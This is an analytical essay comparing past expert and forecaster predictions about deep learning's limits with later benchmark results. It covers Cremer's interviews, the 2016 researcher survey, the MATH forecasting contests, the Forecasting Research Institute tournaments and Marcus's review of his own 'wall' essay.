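Karpathy, Sutton and Sutskever each think something different is missing from current systems, and experts disagreed similarly before GPT-3. In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Oxford and Cambridge, asked 25 experts what was stopping deep learning from reaching human-level intelligence. She defined human-level intelligence as performing like an average adult on tests of the mental abilities that paid work requires.

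### Twenty-five interviews

Cremer interviewed eight machine learning researchers, seven other computer scientists, three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. She chose them for the variety of their arguments, so the interviews are not evidence of how common any view was. Most worked in or near London, Oxford, Cambridge or San Francisco. Cremer did all the interviews and sorted the answers herself, and another researcher might have grouped them differently.

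Together the experts named 40 limitations. Cremer then looked for issues that both optimists and pessimists used to support their positions, and found five:

1. Do neural networks form abstract concepts effectively?
2. Is their success on new examples a reason for optimism?
3. Can deep learning build compact models of what causes what, and does it need to?
4. Would long-term, hierarchical planning emerge if networks trained in complex enough surroundings?
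5. Does a system have to learn by intervening in the real world, and can deep learning support that?

The optimists thought researchers might already have all the basic ideas they needed. They expected trial and error to work even without a good theory of deep learning, and suggested that reasoning and planning might appear as networks grew. One thought that incremental steps, such as training on the code on GitHub, could lead to superintelligence.

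The pessimists agreed that deep learning was useful but thought essential insights were still missing. They considered scaling infeasible or inefficient, because each new feature seemed to require disproportionately more data. Several based their views on animal intelligence. One pointed out that most tasks people care about don't come with plenty of labelled data and a clear definition.

Raiman and colleagues found signs of sub-goals inside OpenAI Five. This gives some support to the optimists about planning, although OpenAI had rewarded the system for intermediate achievements.

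When the study came out in 2021, gwern objected that the interviews predated GPT-3 and much of the recent work on planning, so some of the quotations were already obsolete. Gwern also expected the pessimists to repeat themselves more loudly. Cremer replied that a year of progress could not settle the matter because nobody's position had depended on a few papers. She added that beliefs nobody could yet test had influenced both sides. Her reply is a fair defence of the five questions, but the individual limitations are easier to check against later results.

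### Six of the limitations

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) restated limitations from the interviews as abilities that machines would need. The table compares six of them with later evidence.

| Ability | Later evidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar: constructing and taking apart sentences | GPT-4 got every HANS question right where the same words appear in a different order | Reached |
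| Mathematical reasoning: finding proofs and following deductions | Gold-level Olympiad proofs in 2025, and a Navier–Stokes proof that Lean accepted in 2026 | Reached |
| Coping with complex surroundings that lack clear rewards and quick feedback | GPT-6 Astra worked out how to win ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions | Reached in small games, uncertain elsewhere |
| Theorising: proposing testable theories and revising them | Research agents ran hundreds of experiments but drew conclusions too early | Partly reached |
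| Continual learning: learning as new data arrive | A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it relies on notes | Not reached by the network alone |
| Conscious perception: experiencing the world in the first person | There is no agreed test | Nobody can say |

These six are a varied selection, not a random one, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the 40 limitations remain.

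Cremer and Whittlestone also proposed that grammar and mathematical reasoning depend on variable binding, the ability to attach symbols to what a system has learned and reuse them. Marcus's 1997 networks lacked this ability when they failed to copy the last binary digit. Language models have since become good at grammar and mathematics, so either they learned something like variable binding from text or these abilities never required it.

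Cremer and Whittlestone also expected flexible memory to enable continual learning and action in settings where rewards come late. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's context-management software, which fits this idea. But the two researchers drew up the list of dependencies by themselves and called it far from definitive.

### Dates that researchers gave in 2016

Cremer deliberately didn't ask her experts for dates, so nobody can score them as forecasters. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues did ask for dates in an earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of the 1,634 researchers replied in May and June 2016. Each estimated when AI would reach a few milestones, chosen at random from a list of 32. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each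 person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates below are when the average reached 50%.

| Milestone | Even chance by about | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Reached by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee | 2022 | Not reached by February 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | Not reached by February 2023, though AlphaStar had played at professional level |
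| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Reached by February 2023 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Disputed |
| Match the best contestants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 beat the best human score in 2025, on problems already public |
| Routinely pose and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Uncertain, as specialists have barely begun to review OpenAI's manuscripts |

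The February 2023 judgements come from Levermore (2023), who checked all 32 milestones for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He judged that AI had reached 10 of them, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9.

Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if the time until each of their predicted dates had been multiplied by 1.5, and 0.29 if it had been divided by 1.5, so their general sense of the pace was good.

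The score is weaker evidence that the researchers knew which abilities would come first. A forecaster who expected 9 of the 32 milestones to be reached, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost as well. Levermore rounded the researchers' probabilities down, which made their forecasts look somewhat worse than they were. He found that progress had been faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

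Later events have widened that difference. The Putnam result came about 25 years earlier than the researchers had predicted, while laundry folding, which they expected in under six years, was late. The researchers shared the critics' doubts about mathematics and were too confident about work with physical objects.

The Atari milestone shows how hard it can be to tell whether a prediction has come true. Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in its suite in 2020, but Levermore counted the milestone as unmet. The wording requires success at all Atari games, and the suite is only a selection, so a reasonable judge could decide either way.

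The researchers' long-range answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. They gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. When asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, a logically similar question, they said 122 years. Because the dates change so much with the wording, they are poor evidence for or against any claim about what deep learning will eventually do.

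### Forecasting the MATH benchmark

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created MATH, set up a forecasting contest in August 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores on four benchmarks, with $5,000 in prizes for each. For MATH, where the record was 6.9%, they predicted 12.7% by 30 June 2022. Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that Minerva scored 50.3%. On MMLU, the test of academic subjects, they predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were at the extreme high end of what the forecasters had thought possible.

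Hypermind's software limited how uncertain a forecast could be, which may have made the forecasters look worse. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, for a forecast without this limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score on MATH would exceed 50.3% by 2026. Steinhardt thinks a typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse, and recalls being told that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

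Chance also affected the result. Google released Minerva on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier the record was about 7%, and the same forecasters would have appeared slightly too optimistic, which is a good reason not to judge forecasters on a single date. They still underestimated progress, because Minerva had almost reached the score they predicted for 2025.

One exception to the faster-than-expected progress was adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a system can recognise images that someone has altered to fool it. Scores on it rose somewhat more slowly than forecast. Vulnerability to such images was one of the weaknesses on Marcus's 2018 list.

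Forecasts for MATH were more accurate the following year. The record reached 69.6% in June 2023. Steinhardt had put the chance of a higher score at 59%, so he was slightly too optimistic (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). Forecasts on the public site Metaculus were about as accurate as his. Hypermind's forecasters gave a reasonable range for MATH but again greatly underestimated the MMLU score.

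The outcome also depended on the rules, which excluded a result about 10 points higher because its developers had used forbidden training data. Below Steinhardt's post, one reader asked about a later score of 84.3% from a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Another replied that the questions were meant to be answered without a calculator, since a short program can solve some competition problems by trying every answer. Forecasters need to know in advance whether they are predicting how well a model does difficult mathematics with a computer or without one.

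### Which forecasts were too low

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on general questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

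| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. Experts predicted that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon capture than took place. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend.

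The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel whose members, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), include highly cited scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel returned to a question from its first round and forecast METR's time horizons. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That conclusion is about benchmarks, and accurate forecasts of test scores don't guarantee accurate forecasts of anything else. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

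Some recent forecasts have been close to the actual results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also fairly close on programming and computer use, but they were 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, analysed a Metaculus tournament and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computation, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. If this is typical, forecasters have underestimated how well models will do on tests and overestimated some of the changes people expect to accompany that progress.

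### The argument from the critics' record

Supporters of deep learning often generalise from these surprises. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that sceptics had repeatedly named things deep learning could not do and had quickly been proved wrong, so people should not bet against it now. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has similarly said that scaling has got past one supposed barrier after another.

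The argument has some merit. Forecasters and critics underestimated progress in mathematics, and LeCun's prediction about pushing a table was wrong. People who treat a system's current failures as permanent have a poor record, which is a good reason to doubt the next person who reasons that way. But this record supports only part of the argument, which has several weaknesses.

A prediction that something is impossible, with no date attached, can only be settled by being proved wrong. Even if half of all such claims were true, every settled one would be false. A list of refuted claims is therefore almost no evidence of how many of the remaining ones are false. Predictions with dates, like those in the 2016 survey, can turn out to be too early or too late, and some of them did.

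How accurate critics look also depends on which claims people choose to remember. Critics look badly wrong on arithmetic, the Winograd schemas and the Olympiad, but their doubts have lasted much longer about continual learning, robots that handle objects as well as people do, and resistance to deliberately altered images. Cremer's list of limitations is a better starting point than either set of examples, because she wrote it before anyone knew the outcomes.

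Critics and supporters may also disagree about whether a success counts. AlphaProof relied on Lean as well as a neural network, the kind of combination Marcus had recommended. Kambhampati considered o1 a different kind of system from earlier language models. Critics cannot be proved wrong if they may treat every added tool, search program or round of reinforcement learning as a concession, and neither can supporters who say scaling works if they may add anything and still call it scaling. Hendrycks and colleagues came closest to avoiding this problem, because they stated the trend they were extending and the number of parameters it implied.

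Supporters have also made predictions that failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, projected that deep learning would replace radiologists. Marcus wrote in 2022 that it had not replaced a single one, and repeated this in 2024. Hinton's prediction was about the whole profession, and a network might read scans as well as a radiologist without being able to do the rest of the job.

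*Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* gives a reason for mistakes like Hinton's. Researchers worked for decades while others told them that neural networks would never succeed, and many of them proved the sceptics wrong. According to the article, they now tend to dismiss any doubt as ignorance, even when it concerns a different kind of problem. Success at a perceptual task such as recognising speech is weak evidence that deep learning can predict who will commit a crime, which depends on future events that may not be predictable from the available data.

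The article accepts that deep learning is unusually general and that building larger networks has brought much progress. It predates many of the results on research mathematics and long software tasks, which go well beyond perception. The rejected papers from Kirgis and colleagues' research agents suggest that the article's warning about moving from the laboratory to the workplace has held up better.

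### Marcus grades his own essay

Critics can also be generous in judging their own record. In March 2024, two years after *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus published an assessment of it, *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He reviewed about twenty statements from the essay, calling most of them still true and several pending, and marked none as wrong. He concluded that the essay was "right on the money", though he would update the examples and slightly soften the title.

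Marcus acknowledged immense progress, including GPT-4, but said the essay had been about obstacles to general intelligence. He also counted some new systems in his favour, including AlphaGeometry, which combines a neural network with symbolic reasoning, and language models that look up documents before answering, a technique he considers symbolic.

These statements would have been hard to prove wrong. Nobody disputed that AI attracts hype, and the statement that scaling laws "might not hold forever" is compatible with any result. Marcus complained that deep learning systems often make stupid errors but gave no rate, so his claim would remain true even if such errors became much rarer. He also chose the statements and graded them himself.

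It is fairer to judge the essay by what it led readers to expect. If "a wall" meant that progress would soon stop, Marcus was wrong, since the record on MATH rose from about 7% to 69.6% within sixteen months of the essay. If he meant that larger models would not become reliable enough to trust with everyday reasoning, he had a good case in 2024, and GPT-5.5's results on MechReasoner still give it some support.

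The evidence is mixed on his view that progress would require symbolic methods. AlphaProof supported it in 2024, but a year later models that wrote their proofs in English scored higher at the Olympiad. OpenAI and Google disclosed too little about those models to rule out the use of symbolic methods during training.

### How the verdict depends on "cannot"

Much of the disagreement about who was right comes from reading the claims differently. The table applies the three readings of "cannot" to each claim.

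| Claim | In principle | At practical scale | Systems at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot plan far ahead | Wrong | Wrong for games that a laboratory can simulate cheaply, disputed for open-ended work | Largely right in 2017 |
| Cannot leave toy worlds | Wrong | Wrong where engineers have a good simulator, uncertain elsewhere | Largely right in 2019 |
| Cannot understand language | Wrong about answering complicated questions, untestable about meaning | Wrong about most test questions, unsettled about reliable everyday reasoning | Right in 2018 |
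| Cannot do difficult mathematics | Wrong | Right that size alone was too slow. Whether the rest was wrong depends on what counts as a new algorithm | Right in 2021 |

Aschenbrenner's argument looks strongest if critics meant that no neural network could ever do these things. Marcus's report card seems most accurate as a description of the systems of 2022. But most of the original claims were about what deep learning could do at a practical scale, and both sides have gotten some of those predictions wrong.
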